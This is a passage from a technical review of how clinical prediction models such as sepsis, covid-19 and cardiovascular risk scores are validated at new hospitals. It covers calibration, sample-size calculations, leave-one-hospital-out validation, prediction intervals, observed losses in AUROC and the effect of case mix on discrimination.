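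Finally, the team reports calibration as well as AUROC, preferably with a plot of predicted against observed risk. In the review of 78 studies, 68% did not report calibration. An overall figure isn't enough, because errors in different age groups can largely cancel out. Among 1.1 million British women, the Framingham score, an American formula for ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, predicted 3% more events than occurred. But Riley and colleagues show that it overestimated risk between the ages of 40 and 64 and underestimated it between 70 and 74.

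### How many patients with the outcome

The older rule of thumb comes from studies that repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and checked how stable the results were. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) did this with six published models in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, and recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, ideally 200 or more. Later guidance recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each if the study plots a calibration curve.

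Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that no single sample size suits every model and setting. They took a model of deterioration in covid-19 patients, assumed that its predictions were perfectly calibrated, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, with about 43 events per study. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from 0% to about 30%, so a team running one such study could easily have concluded that the model was poorly calibrated. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, also found calculated sample sizes more reliable than rules of thumb.

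The newer method starts from the precision the team wants. The team chooses how wide a 95% confidence interval it can accept for each measure, calculates the sample size for each one, and takes the largest. For the covid-19 model, where 43% of patients deteriorated and the expected AUROC was 0.77, the requirements were:

| Measure | Acceptable width of interval | Patients | Patients with the outcome |
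|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events ÷ predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

Net benefit measures a model's usefulness by weighing true alerts against false ones. The study needs 949 patients, with 408 events, about twice as many events as the stricter rule of thumb requires. Narrowing the confidence interval for the calibration slope to a width of 0.2 would raise this to 2,137 patients but make the calibration curve only slightly more stable, and Riley and colleagues consider the larger sample hard to justify.

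The calculation for the first row is short. If φ is the share of patients with the outcome and SE is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, then:

$$n = \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi \times SE^2}$$

An interval of width 0.22 around 1 corresponds to an SE of 0.056, which requires 423 patients when φ is 0.43. The same precision requires about 4,700 patients at hospital A, where 6.4% of patients develop sepsis, and about 15,600 at hospital B, where 2% do. The sample at each hospital would include roughly 300 patients with sepsis. Hospital B might accept a wider interval, since a 10% relative error in a 2% risk changes few decisions. Even so, the number of events matters far more than the number of admissions.

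### Leaving out one hospital at a time

A group of hospitals that pools its records faces a dilemma. If it keeps some hospitals back for testing, it builds the model on less varied data, and the result depends on which ones it kept back. Internal-external cross-validation avoids this by rotating the hospitals. With five hospitals, the team works as follows:

1. It builds a model on hospitals A, B, C and D, repeating every step of the procedure, and tests it on E.
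2. It starts again, builds a model on A, B, C and E, and tests it on D.
3. It continues until each hospital has been the test site once, which gives five AUROCs and five sets of calibration results.
4. It builds the final model on all five hospitals.

Leave-one-hospital-out cross-validation tests on one whole hospital at a time, with its own patients and practices, whereas ordinary five-fold cross-validation tests on a random fifth of all patients. Both evaluate the way of building the model rather than the final model, which is trained on all the data, so none is left to test it on.

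Collins and colleagues give the example of the covid-19 deterioration model, developed with data from 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. When the developers left out each region in turn, the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is reassuring, but the regions contained 260 hospitals, and a regional average can hide a hospital where the model does badly.

The procedure can also show whether a more complicated model is worth having. Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, built eight models to predict heart failure from the records of 871,687 people at 225 English general practices. Going from four predictors to eight raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.81 but made it vary slightly more between practices. Adding curved effects and interactions, which increased the number of coefficients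 in one version from 8 to 66, did not improve AUROC further and made calibration less consistent.

For databases with hundreds of hospitals or practices, Riley and colleagues (2016) suggest the simpler approach of keeping back 20 or more for validation, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of patients and settings.

### The range to expect at the next hospital

Researchers usually combine results from different hospitals with a random-effects meta-analysis. This method assumes that the model's true AUROC varies between hospitals, and that the measured AUROCs differ because of both this variation and chance.

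Suppose, as an invented example, that the five rounds above gave AUROCs of 0.80, 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.77, each with a standard error of 0.02. The mean is 0.77 and the variance is 0.0021. Chance accounts for 0.02², or 0.0004, so the remaining 0.0017 reflects real differences between hospitals. Its square root, 0.041, is the between-hospital standard deviation, written τ. When hospitals differ in size, the method gives more weight to the more precise results. In practice, researchers first transform the AUROCs to a logit scale, because an AUROC can't exceed 1.

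The analysis produces two intervals. The confidence interval describes how well the average is known, and here it runs from 0.71 to 0.83. The prediction interval describes where the AUROC of a new hospital is likely to fall:

$$\text{mean} \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

SE is the standard error of the mean, here 0.020. The multiplier t is about 2 when there are many hospitals but 3.18 when there are five, because five results give only a rough estimate of how much hospitals vary. The interval is 0.77 ± 0.15, or 0.62 to 0.92. The model could be excellent or nearly useless at a sixth hospital, which the average of 0.77 does not show.

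Adding hospitals shrinks SE but not τ, so the confidence interval can become very narrow while the prediction interval stays wide. The simplest heart failure model had a mean AUROC of 0.792, with a confidence interval of 0.788 to 0.796. The prediction interval was 0.741 to 0.835, more than ten times as wide. On the logit scale, SE was 0.012 and τ was 0.145, so almost all the uncertainty about a new practice came from real differences between practices.

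Averages can be even more misleading for calibration. Riley and colleagues (2016) describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average it predicted 1.02 times the number of clots that occurred, which is almost perfect. But the prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population the model might predict anywhere from 38 to 272 clots for every 100 that occur.

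De Jong and colleagues tested the Wang clinical model in 24 cohorts, ranging from 25 patients to more than 25,000. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.80 and a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. These figures imply a τ of about 0.32 on the logit scale, roughly twice that for the heart failure model. The AUROC could be expected to fall below 0.70 at about one new hospital in seven.

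The model's calibration varied more. For every 100 deaths it predicted, 65 occurred on average, but the prediction interval for a new hospital ran from 23 to 189. Some hospitals would need to lower the predicted risks and others to raise them, so no single correction would work everywhere. The calibration slope was more consistent, with a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66. The whole interval is below 1, so the model's predictions were probably too extreme at almost every hospital, which is easier to correct in advance.

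A prediction interval assumes that the next hospital resembles the ones already tested. Hospitals that share data for research are often large, well staffed and good at keeping records, so a model's performance at small rural hospitals may fall outside the interval more often than the formula implies.

### Can a model ever be "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should describe a prediction model as validated. Their argument has three premises.

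Patients vary between hospitals, even when the hospitals apply the same entry rules. In a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres, the mean age at the nine largest ranged from 43 to 56. The tumour was malignant in 26% of women at specialist cancer centres and 10% of women elsewhere.

The second is that measurements vary. In another ovarian study, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals recorded whether their patients used hormonal therapy. The share recorded as using it ranged from none to about 20%, depending on the clinician. A follow-up survey found that some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Measuring more carefully at a new hospital may not help, because the model's weights were fitted to the training measurements, including their flaws.

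Their third premise is that patients and measurements both change over time, as happened with EuroSCORE. Using a model can also cause such a change. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat patients early enough to prevent the outcome, those patients count as false alarms, which makes the model appear less accurate.

A model's performance will therefore differ between places and years, and any one study is only a snapshot. Van Calster and colleagues also object to declaring a model valid because it passes a fixed threshold, such as an AUROC above 0.7. Debray and colleagues add that the word "validation" wrongly suggests a yes-or-no answer, when the purpose is to measure how well a model performs.

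The premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that performance varies, not by how much. A hospital should treat a model whose AUROC ranges from 0.75 to 0.77 very differently from one whose AUROC ranges from 0.63 to 0.87. Testing at many hospitals measures this variation. Van Calster and colleagues accept this. They write that if a model performed well on recent data from tens of varied locations, with little difference between them, the result would be important and reassuring, but would not guarantee good performance at a new location. Collins and colleagues take the same position.

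The remaining dispute is mostly about a word, and Sperrin and colleagues offer a sensible replacement, which is to call a model "valid for" the populations and settings where someone has tested it. Wide testing justifies some confidence, though less than the published record may suggest, because Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers and journals mostly publish favourable results. Both they and Van Calster and colleagues oppose journals requiring an external validation in every paper that presents a new model, since this encourages teams to find one convenient dataset that gives a good result. Whether a hospital should instead rely on testing a model on its own patients is a separate question.

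### When the new patients resemble the old ones

A good result at one new hospital can mislead if that hospital happens to resemble the one where the model was trained. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models on each hospital's patients and tested them on patients from the others, analysing those who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy. They measured calibration as the average gap between predicted and observed risk of recurrence, where 0 is perfect.

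Models trained at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore on patients treated with surgery alone had a gap below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, Austria. Testing only in Rotterdam and Yokohama could have made the models look successful on two continents. They probably did well there because the cancer returned about as often as it did in Baltimore. Only 22% to 25% of patients in Baltimore, Rotterdam and Yokohama were alive without recurrence after five years, compared with 62% in Graz. Across all pairs of hospitals, the gap tended to be larger when the patients and their outcomes were less alike, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 with chemotherapy.

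These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the 20 pairs in each analysis come from only five hospitals and the measure of similarity includes the outcome itself. A model that predicts that most cancers will return is bound to overestimate risk at a hospital where most don't. Still, the Johns Hopkins example doesn't depend on the correlations, and it shows that geographic distance is a poor guide to how demanding a test is.

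A model can be well calibrated at a similar hospital and still be of little use there. The model from Graz was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, another low-risk hospital, but it gave nearly everyone there a predicted risk between about 20% and 45%. It did little to help doctors decide whom to treat differently.

Researchers can try to adjust for differences in patient mix between hospitals by reweighting a model's results. Suppose a sepsis model catches 70% of cases among emergency patients and 50% among surgical patients. At the validation hospital, 80% of sepsis cases are emergency patients and the rest are surgical, so the model catches 66% overall. At a hospital where 40% are emergency patients, researchers would expect it to catch 58%. Sperrin and colleagues recommend this reweighting when no data exist from the place that intends to use the model.

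Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, extend the idea to individual patients. Using data from the development hospitals, they train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs unfamiliar kinds of patient less accurately, so the size of the error indicates how far a new patient is from the development population. If the model is meant for the development hospitals, the researchers reweight the external patients to resemble the patients there. If it is meant for the external hospital, they leave the patient mix as it is and report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients.

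Researchers built a model to predict death within 30 days for 10,693 patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They left out one hospital at a time and tested the model there. At four of the hospitals, the model did worse than in internal validation. After reweighting to account for differences between patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four, which suggests that the patients were different and the model was sound. At the fourth, most of the gap remained. In every hospital, errors were larger for patients unlike those in the training data, and the researchers suggest withholding predictions for such patients or adapting the model.

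The approach is promising, but this trial of it included few deaths. About 3% of patients died, or roughly 45 to 80 per hospital, which is below even the old minimum of 100, and each subgroup had far fewer. The main measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). For a rare outcome, it rises with the death rate even when predictions are perfectly calibrated, so if unusual patients are also sicker, some of their larger errors would appear with any model. Reweighting also adjusts only for differences present in the data, so it cannot correct for a hospital that measures or labels things differently.

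## How far accuracy falls at new hospitals

Few developers publish a test of their model at another hospital. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies that used machine learning on coded and numerical records to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of these (14.7%) included a test at a hospital that supplied none of the training data. The share rose from 2 of 28 studies in 2018 to 32 of 134 in 2022.

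### The average loss in intensive care

Eighty-two of the 84 studies reported AUROC, which was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital than in internal validation (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model with an AUROC of 0.80 is 0.30 better than guessing, so with this drop it would lose about an eighth of its advantage. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, far more variation than chance would produce. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The average loss is smaller than the median, probably because the statistical method used to calculate the average gives less weight to imprecise and extreme results.

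Rockenschaub and colleagues found no evidence that models predicting death transfer better to new hospitals than models predicting sepsis or kidney injury, even though hospitals record deaths reliably and researchers have to infer the other two from other data. The two groups of models differed by only 0.003.

The average loss may be a poor guide to the 488 models that nobody tested elsewhere. When a study compared several algorithms, the reviewers recorded the one that did best in internal validation. This choice tends to inflate the internal score, so part of the loss would probably have appeared with new patients at the same hospital. But developers who plan an external test may take more care to build a model that transfers, so the untested models could lose more.

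The evidence also comes from very few places. Of the 84 studies, 70 (83.3%) used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used nothing else. The average loss therefore mostly describes moves between one Boston hospital and a group of other American ones. *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy* (2026) still relies on these databases. Researchers trained the model on one release of MIMIC-IV and counted a later release as an external cohort, although its patients come from the same Boston hospital. The other two external cohorts were eICU and a Chinese hospital. Losses can be larger when a model moves to a single unfamiliar hospital. *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026) tested three models that predict death in patients whose sepsis has damaged the liver. Their AUROCs fell by 0.066 to 0.106 at one Chinese centre.

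### Results from one pair of hospitals to the next

Because eICU covers many hospitals, researchers can use it to measure how much the loss of accuracy depends on where a model is trained and where it is tested. Researchers prepared data on 70,126 intensive-care stays from 179 of these hospitals. At each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a simple logistic regression with 14 predictors to estimate the risk of death in hospital, then tested it at the other nine.

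The median AUROC at a test hospital was 0.80, and the middle half of the results were between 0.78 and 0.83. The median loss was only 0.018, but AUROC fell by more than 0.065 in a quarter of the tests and rose by more than 0.032 in another quarter. Models from the hospital with the most patients, where the death rate was unusually low, had a median loss of 0.087. Calibration was a more consistent problem. The median calibration slope was 0.85, so predictions at new hospitals were usually too extreme.

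The researchers also pooled all 179 hospitals into four US regions, then trained models on one region and tested them on another. The median loss in AUROC fell to 0.001, and the median calibration slope rose to 0.97. Pooling probably helped, but the regional models also had three times as many training patients.

The researchers compared the share of deaths the models missed among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, with the share missed among everyone else. The two shares typically differed by about nine percentage points when a model moved between hospitals, and by four when it moved between regions. The models sometimes did worse for the minority group and sometimes for the majority, and neither overall AUROC nor overall calibration showed the gap.

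### Cardiovascular models

Researchers have studied models for heart disease and stroke for longer, and have tested some of them dozens of times. In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) looked for external tests, up to March 2017, of 1,382 models listed in a registry. The models were published between 1990 and early 2015, and some were built on trials or patient registries rather than hospital records. The researchers found 2,030 tests, but 58% of the models had none.

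The median AUROC was 0.77 in development and 0.73 in external tests, and 81% of the tests gave a lower AUROC than the developers had reported. Wessler and colleagues measured each loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing, and the median loss was 11%. Two clinicians also rated how closely the test patients resembled the development patients, based on factors such as where doctors recruited them, what treatment they had and when.

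| Test patients compared with the original ones | Tests | Median loss of advantage over guessing | What a model at 0.80 would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | 3.7% | 0.79 |
| Related | 862 | 9.0% | 0.77 |
| Distantly related | 717 | 17.2% | 0.75 |

The closely related group lost little accuracy partly because it includes some tests on a non-random part of the original data, which are barely external. Results also varied between tests of the same model. Researchers had tested one version of EuroSCORE, a formula for estimating risk in heart surgery, 94 times, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.90.

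### Covid-19 models, unchanged and rebuilt

Hospitals soon tested models developed during the pandemic on their own patients. In one comparison, the models had a mean AUROC of 0.828 in the papers that introduced them. Researchers applied the models with published weights unchanged at a new site, and these averaged 0.66. They rebuilt the models without published weights on local patients, using the same variables, and these averaged 0.755. Both averages were below the published one, but they come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of rebuilding.

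*Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* tested eight published models on the most recent patients at the researchers' own institution. The researchers had found 41 papers, but only eight described a model fully enough and used variables that the institution recorded. The eight models had AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.89. The best used only three variables and had a higher AUROC than the institution's own model for predicting death (0.84), although the confidence intervals overlapped widely. All eight were developed on Chinese patients, so accuracy does not always fall much when a model is used far from where it was developed.

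On average, the models could not produce a prediction for 27% of patients because laboratory results were missing. An AUROC calculated on the remaining patients does not reflect these missing predictions.

### One model in Berlin, scored several ways

The size of the loss also depends on how researchers score the predictions. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a team at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, tested neural networks trained on Boston patients in the MIMIC-IV database. Every hour, the networks estimated the risk that sepsis would begin within the next six hours. The team ran them unchanged on 40,132 stays in Charité's intensive-care units between 2012 and 2021. AUROC fell from 0.84 on held-back Boston patients to 0.67 in Berlin.

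This loss of 0.17 is more than four times the average that Rockenschaub and colleagues found. In earlier work, models trained on MIMIC-IV lost 0.07 on a Swiss database, 0.09 on one from Amsterdam and 0.10 on eICU. Part of the Berlin loss may come from the outcome label. The Berlin data had no record of bacterial cultures, so the team inferred infection when patients received at least three days of antibiotics.

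The fall in accuracy would mean many more false alarms for staff. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, patients who never developed sepsis triggered 0.25 alarms an hour in Boston and 0.55 in Berlin. Silencing the system for four hours after each alarm cut these rates to 0.06 and 0.14, but Berlin's rate was still more than twice Boston's.

The 0.67 figure comes from continuous evaluation, which scores every hourly prediction. Fixed-horizon evaluation, which uses one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis began, gave 0.61. Peak-score evaluation, which uses each patient's highest prediction during the stay, gave about the same result as continuous evaluation.

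Each method needs an end point for patients who never developed sepsis. The simplest choice is the end of their stay, but they are usually well by then, so a model can easily rank them below patients about to develop sepsis. Onset matching instead pairs each of them with a randomly chosen sepsis patient and uses the number of hours from admission to that patient's sepsis onset as the end point. In continuous evaluation, matching lowered the Boston AUROC by 0.06 and hardly changed the Berlin AUROC, so the loss between the two cities shrank from 0.17 to 0.11.

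Matching had the opposite effect on the peak score, raising it by 0.08 in Berlin. Patients who stay longer have more predictions, and so more chances of a high one by luck. Cutting the stays of patients without sepsis to a comparable length removed this effect. Depending on the method, the same model's AUROC on the Berlin data ranged from 0.61 to about 0.75.

Lauritsen and colleagues found that scoring at a fixed time before sepsis inflated AUROC, but in Berlin it lowered AUROC, so readers cannot apply a standard correction. The Berlin team prefers continuous evaluation without matching because it is closest to how an alert would run on a ward, which is a good reason for a hospital choosing a model to prefer it too. But a comparison between hospitals is fair only if researchers score the model the same way at both, and in many published comparisons they don't report how they handled patients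 without sepsis.

### Models that kept their accuracy

Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a neural network, using data from its own patients from 2014 and 2015, and has used it in routine care since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

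Whether this is a gain or a loss depends on which Duke figure it is compared with. Valan and colleagues cite 0.882 from internal validation and 0.943 from temporal validation, and elsewhere give 0.83 for the original model. On any of these comparisons, the model ranked patients about as well in Ohio as in North Carolina, several years later and during a pandemic. The results for alerts were less consistent.

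| Emergency department | Visits | AUROC | PPV when the model catches 60% of cases | Cases caught when PPV is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 121,131 | 0.919 | 23.9% | 76.2% |
| Barberton Hospital | 48,244 | 0.906 | 23.1% | 70.9% |
| Green (stand-alone) | 22,893 | 0.960 | 16.3% | 27.0% |
| Wadsworth (stand-alone) | 12,737 | 0.928 | 20.1% | 61.2% |

Green had the highest AUROC but the least useful alerts, probably because sepsis is rarer there. Comparing only AUROCs would have suggested that the model would work best at Green.

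Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factor analysis and creation of an externally-validated prediction model*, report a similar success with a much simpler model, a logistic regression with 13 predictors that estimates the risk of a stroke within 30 days of non-cardiac surgery. They built it at a military hospital in Beijing, where 525 of 223,415 patients had a stroke. AUROC was 0.878 in internal validation, and 0.897 and 0.895 at two hospitals elsewhere in China.

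The study's exclusions make the second of these results hard to interpret. The researchers left out short operations, patients under regional anaesthesia and patients with too much missing data, among others. This removed about 40% of patients in Beijing and at Nanfang Hospital, but 88% at Henan Provincial People's Hospital, so the Henan result may not apply to most of that hospital's patients. The model also overestimated risk for the patients it placed highest. And because stroke after surgery is so rare, most of the patients flagged won't have one, even with a high AUROC. At the threshold Ma and colleagues chose, the model had a sensitivity of 0.874 and a specificity of 0.544, which would mean about one stroke for every 220 patients flagged in Beijing.

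Models that predict infection after surgery have had mixed results. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict sepsis and related complications, mostly after abdominal surgery. One model, GloSSI, predicts infection of the surgical wound and had an AUROC of 0.738 on its 14,019 development patients and 0.730 on 8,464 others, with a calibration slope of 1.008. A model of sepsis after surgery for a blocked intestine had an AUROC of 0.876 in internal validation and 0.873, 0.896 and 0.926 in three external cohorts. Its AUROC on the three cohorts combined was 0.863, lower than in any one of them. This can happen when a model ranks patients well within each hospital but gives higher scores at one hospital than at another. The AUROC of another model of sepsis after abdominal surgery fell from 0.892 to 0.782.

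A few differences may explain why some models held up. For the model whose accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.782, researchers defined sepsis by billing codes in development and by a clinical rule in the external test. Valan and colleagues defined it by one computer rule based on vital signs, laboratory results and an order for a blood culture. Most of those measurements are also inputs to Sepsis Watch, and this overlap makes the outcome easier to predict. Emergency departments also see many people with minor complaints, whom a model can easily rank below patients with sepsis, whereas everyone in the Berlin study was already in intensive care. The stroke model's three hospitals were all in China and had similar stroke rates, between 0.23% and 0.36%. Several of its predictors, such as age, a previous stroke and the type of surgery, also mean much the same everywhere.

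Simpler models may also lose less accuracy at new hospitals. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) transferred models of death, length of stay and readmission between the university hospital in Dresden and MIMIC-IV. Models of low and medium complexity kept their accuracy significantly better than the most complex ones. In Berlin, a plain logistic regression matched or beat the neural network at some prediction times, although it had been clearly worse in Boston. But complex models can also transfer successfully, as Sepsis Watch, a neural network, did.

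### Small samples, favourable tests and the limits of AUROC

Many external tests are too small to detect a typical loss. In the cardiovascular review, the median test had 861 patients, and the median number with the outcome was 68. At that size, an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.80. Such a test would probably not detect a loss of 0.04, the average in intensive care, and could show a loss of 0.05 by chance when there was none. Chance therefore exaggerates both failures and successes in small tests, and it must account for some of the wide range in EuroSCORE's results.

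Developers' own tests also look better than other people's. Wessler and colleagues found that models kept about ten percentage points more of their advantage over guessing when the external test appeared in the same paper as the model than when unconnected researchers ran it later. After they adjusted for other differences, such as how closely the patients matched, the gap shrank to 5.5 points and could have been due to chance. Developers may choose similar hospitals, or may not publish a test that goes badly. Sepsis Watch and the stroke model were both tested by people from the institutions that built them. Independent tests are rare, and Alghoul and colleagues found one among their 45 studies. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of publication bias in the intensive-care results, but some tests may still have gone unpublished.

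Almost all of these figures are AUROCs, which can stay steady while a model becomes much less useful. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis prediction contest that scored models on whether they raised alerts at a useful time, from 12 hours before sepsis began to three hours after. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, AUROC fell only mildly, but the usefulness score was worse than the score for making no predictions. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* describes a covid-19 model that kept most of its discrimination on 2,892 later patients at the same six hospitals, while its PPV dropped because fewer patients were dying or needing a ventilator. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a recent test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across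 four US health systems, along with low PPV and a heavy load of alerts.

Measuring calibration might show larger losses, as it did in the eICU hospitals, but researchers often don't report it. Only 53% of the cardiovascular tests reported any measure of calibration, and many of those gave a single pass-or-fail statistic that doesn't show whether the predicted risks were too high or too low. Nine of the 45 surgical studies included a proper calibration analysis.

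## Different patients: how case mix alone changes measured accuracy

A model can score lower at a new hospital even when its predictions are still correct. Suppose age were the only thing that affected the risk of dying after an operation, and a model had learned its effect exactly. The model would rank patients well at a hospital that operates on people aged 20 to 90, because their risks would differ greatly. At a hospital that operates only on people in their seventies, every predicted risk would still be right, but the risks would be so similar that AUROC might be little better than 0.5.

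Differences in case mix explain some of the accuracy losses in the previous section. A hospital that finds a lower AUROC therefore needs to know whether the model's predictions are wrong for its patients or whether those patients are harder to tell apart.

### Two kinds of shift

Let x be the information the model uses about a patient and y the outcome. Statisticians split the distribution of x and y at a hospital into two parts. P(x) is how often each combination of age, laboratory results and other inputs occurs among the hospital's patients, and P(y|x) is the risk of the outcome for a patient with a given x. Distribution shift can change either part or both.

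In the 17-centre study of ovarian tumours, P(x) differed between centres. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) report that median tumour size ranged from 49 to 70 mm across the nine largest centres, in addition to the age differences mentioned earlier. The models had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. The mix of patients probably explains part of that gap, but the centres may have differed in other ways too. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) isolates the effect of P(x) by using real patients from eICU hospitals with different age and ethnic mixes, and simulating the outcomes so that each patient's true risk is known.

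Bertsimas and colleagues give two possible causes of a change in P(y|x) among their cancer patients. Two people with identical records may have different chances of recurrence because their hospitals treat them differently, or because a genetic alteration that nobody recorded is more common at one hospital. Recording practices can also change P(y|x). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient.

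### How the spread of risk determines AUROC

A short formula shows how much a change in P(x) can matter. Let s be the model's log-odds score, the LP of the logistic formula given earlier. The formula needs two assumptions:

- Among patients without the outcome, s follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ.
- The model is correct, so a patient with score s has odds of exactly e^s of having the outcome.

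Let f₀ and f₁ be the distributions of scores among patients without and with the outcome. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the outcome at score s are the overall odds multiplied by f₁(s)/f₀(s). The model is correct, so these odds equal e^s, and therefore:

$$f_1(s) \;\propto\; e^{s} f_0(s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(s-\frac{(s-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-m-\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

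This is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation, but its mean is higher by σ². Now pick one random patient with the outcome and one without. The difference between their scores has mean σ² and variance 2σ². AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

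Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of patients with the outcome does not appear in the formula, so AUROC depends only on how widely the patients' risks are spread. The table shows the formula's results for two invented hospitals that use the same correct model and where 10% of patients have the outcome.

| | Varied patients (σ = 1.2) | Similar patients (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
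| Median predicted risk, patients without the outcome | 5% | 7% |
| Median predicted risk, patients with the outcome | 19% | 13% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| PPV when the model catches 60% of cases | 28% | 19% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, and retraining it with the same predictors could not improve it. But the loss of accuracy still affects staff, who would respond to more than five alerts for each true case at the second hospital, compared with fewer than four at the first.

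Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the formula in a slightly more general form, for any single predictor, and checked it by simulation. It was very accurate for AUROCs below about 0.80 to 0.90 and less accurate when the predictor had a skewed distribution. They also tested it on 9,298 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with a heart attack. For a model of death within 30 days with many predictors, the formula gave 0.855 and the measured AUROC was 0.853. For age alone, the formula gave 0.790 and the measured AUROC was 0.759. The gap was probably larger for age because its distribution was further from normal. The formula is a good guide to the size of the effect, but analysts who have the patients' data can calculate the expected AUROC without assuming a normal distribution.

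### When calibration changes instead

The example assumed that the hospitals differ in P(x) but share the same P(y|x). van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that this assumption suits prognosis, where the predictors are causes of a later outcome. Age and diabetes, for example, affect the risk of a future heart attack. A specialist clinic sees more people with diabetes than a family doctor does, but two people with the same risk factors should have similar risks at either place. Calibration should then hold, and AUROC should vary.

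In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings. A stroke looks much the same on a brain scan at any hospital, but strokes are more common among patients at a specialist stroke centre. The outcome's frequency changes while the findings in people with and without the disease stay the same, so AUROC should stay the same and calibration should fail. At the two hospitals from the first section, 6.4% and 2% of patients develop sepsis. If sepsis produced the same findings at both, a patient whose findings meant a true risk of 20% at hospital A would have a risk of only 7% at hospital B.

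van Amsterdam tested the idea on the registry of cardiovascular models that Wessler and colleagues had reviewed. The relative change in AUROC between development and external validation varied about eight times as much (in variance) for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the argument, but only 16 of the 1,170 tests were of diagnostic models, and the data could not show whether calibration behaved as predicted. Real models also mix the two types of predictor. A sepsis alert may use age, which affects the risk of sepsis, and fever, which sepsis causes, so both AUROC and calibration could change.

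Van Amsterdam suggests that if both AUROC and calibration hold at a new hospital, its patients may hardly differ from the original ones. A prognostic model that stays well calibrated while its AUROC changes has passed a harder test.

### The AUROC to expect from a correct model

Analysts can estimate what the model would score at the new hospital if it were correct, using only the new patients' predictors and the model itself. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe the calculation:

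1. Use the model to predict the risk of each patient at the new hospital.
2. Give each patient a simulated outcome based on that risk, so that a patient with a risk of 30% has the outcome in about 30% of simulations.
3. Calculate AUROC from the simulated outcomes, and repeat at least 100 times for a stable average.

The benchmark AUROC is the AUROC the model would have in the new patients if its predicted risks were correct. The difference between the development AUROC and this benchmark measures the effect of case mix, and the difference between the benchmark and the AUROC calculated from real outcomes measures how wrong the model is about the new patients. Analysts can also refit the model's coefficients to the new patients to see how well the same predictors could do there.

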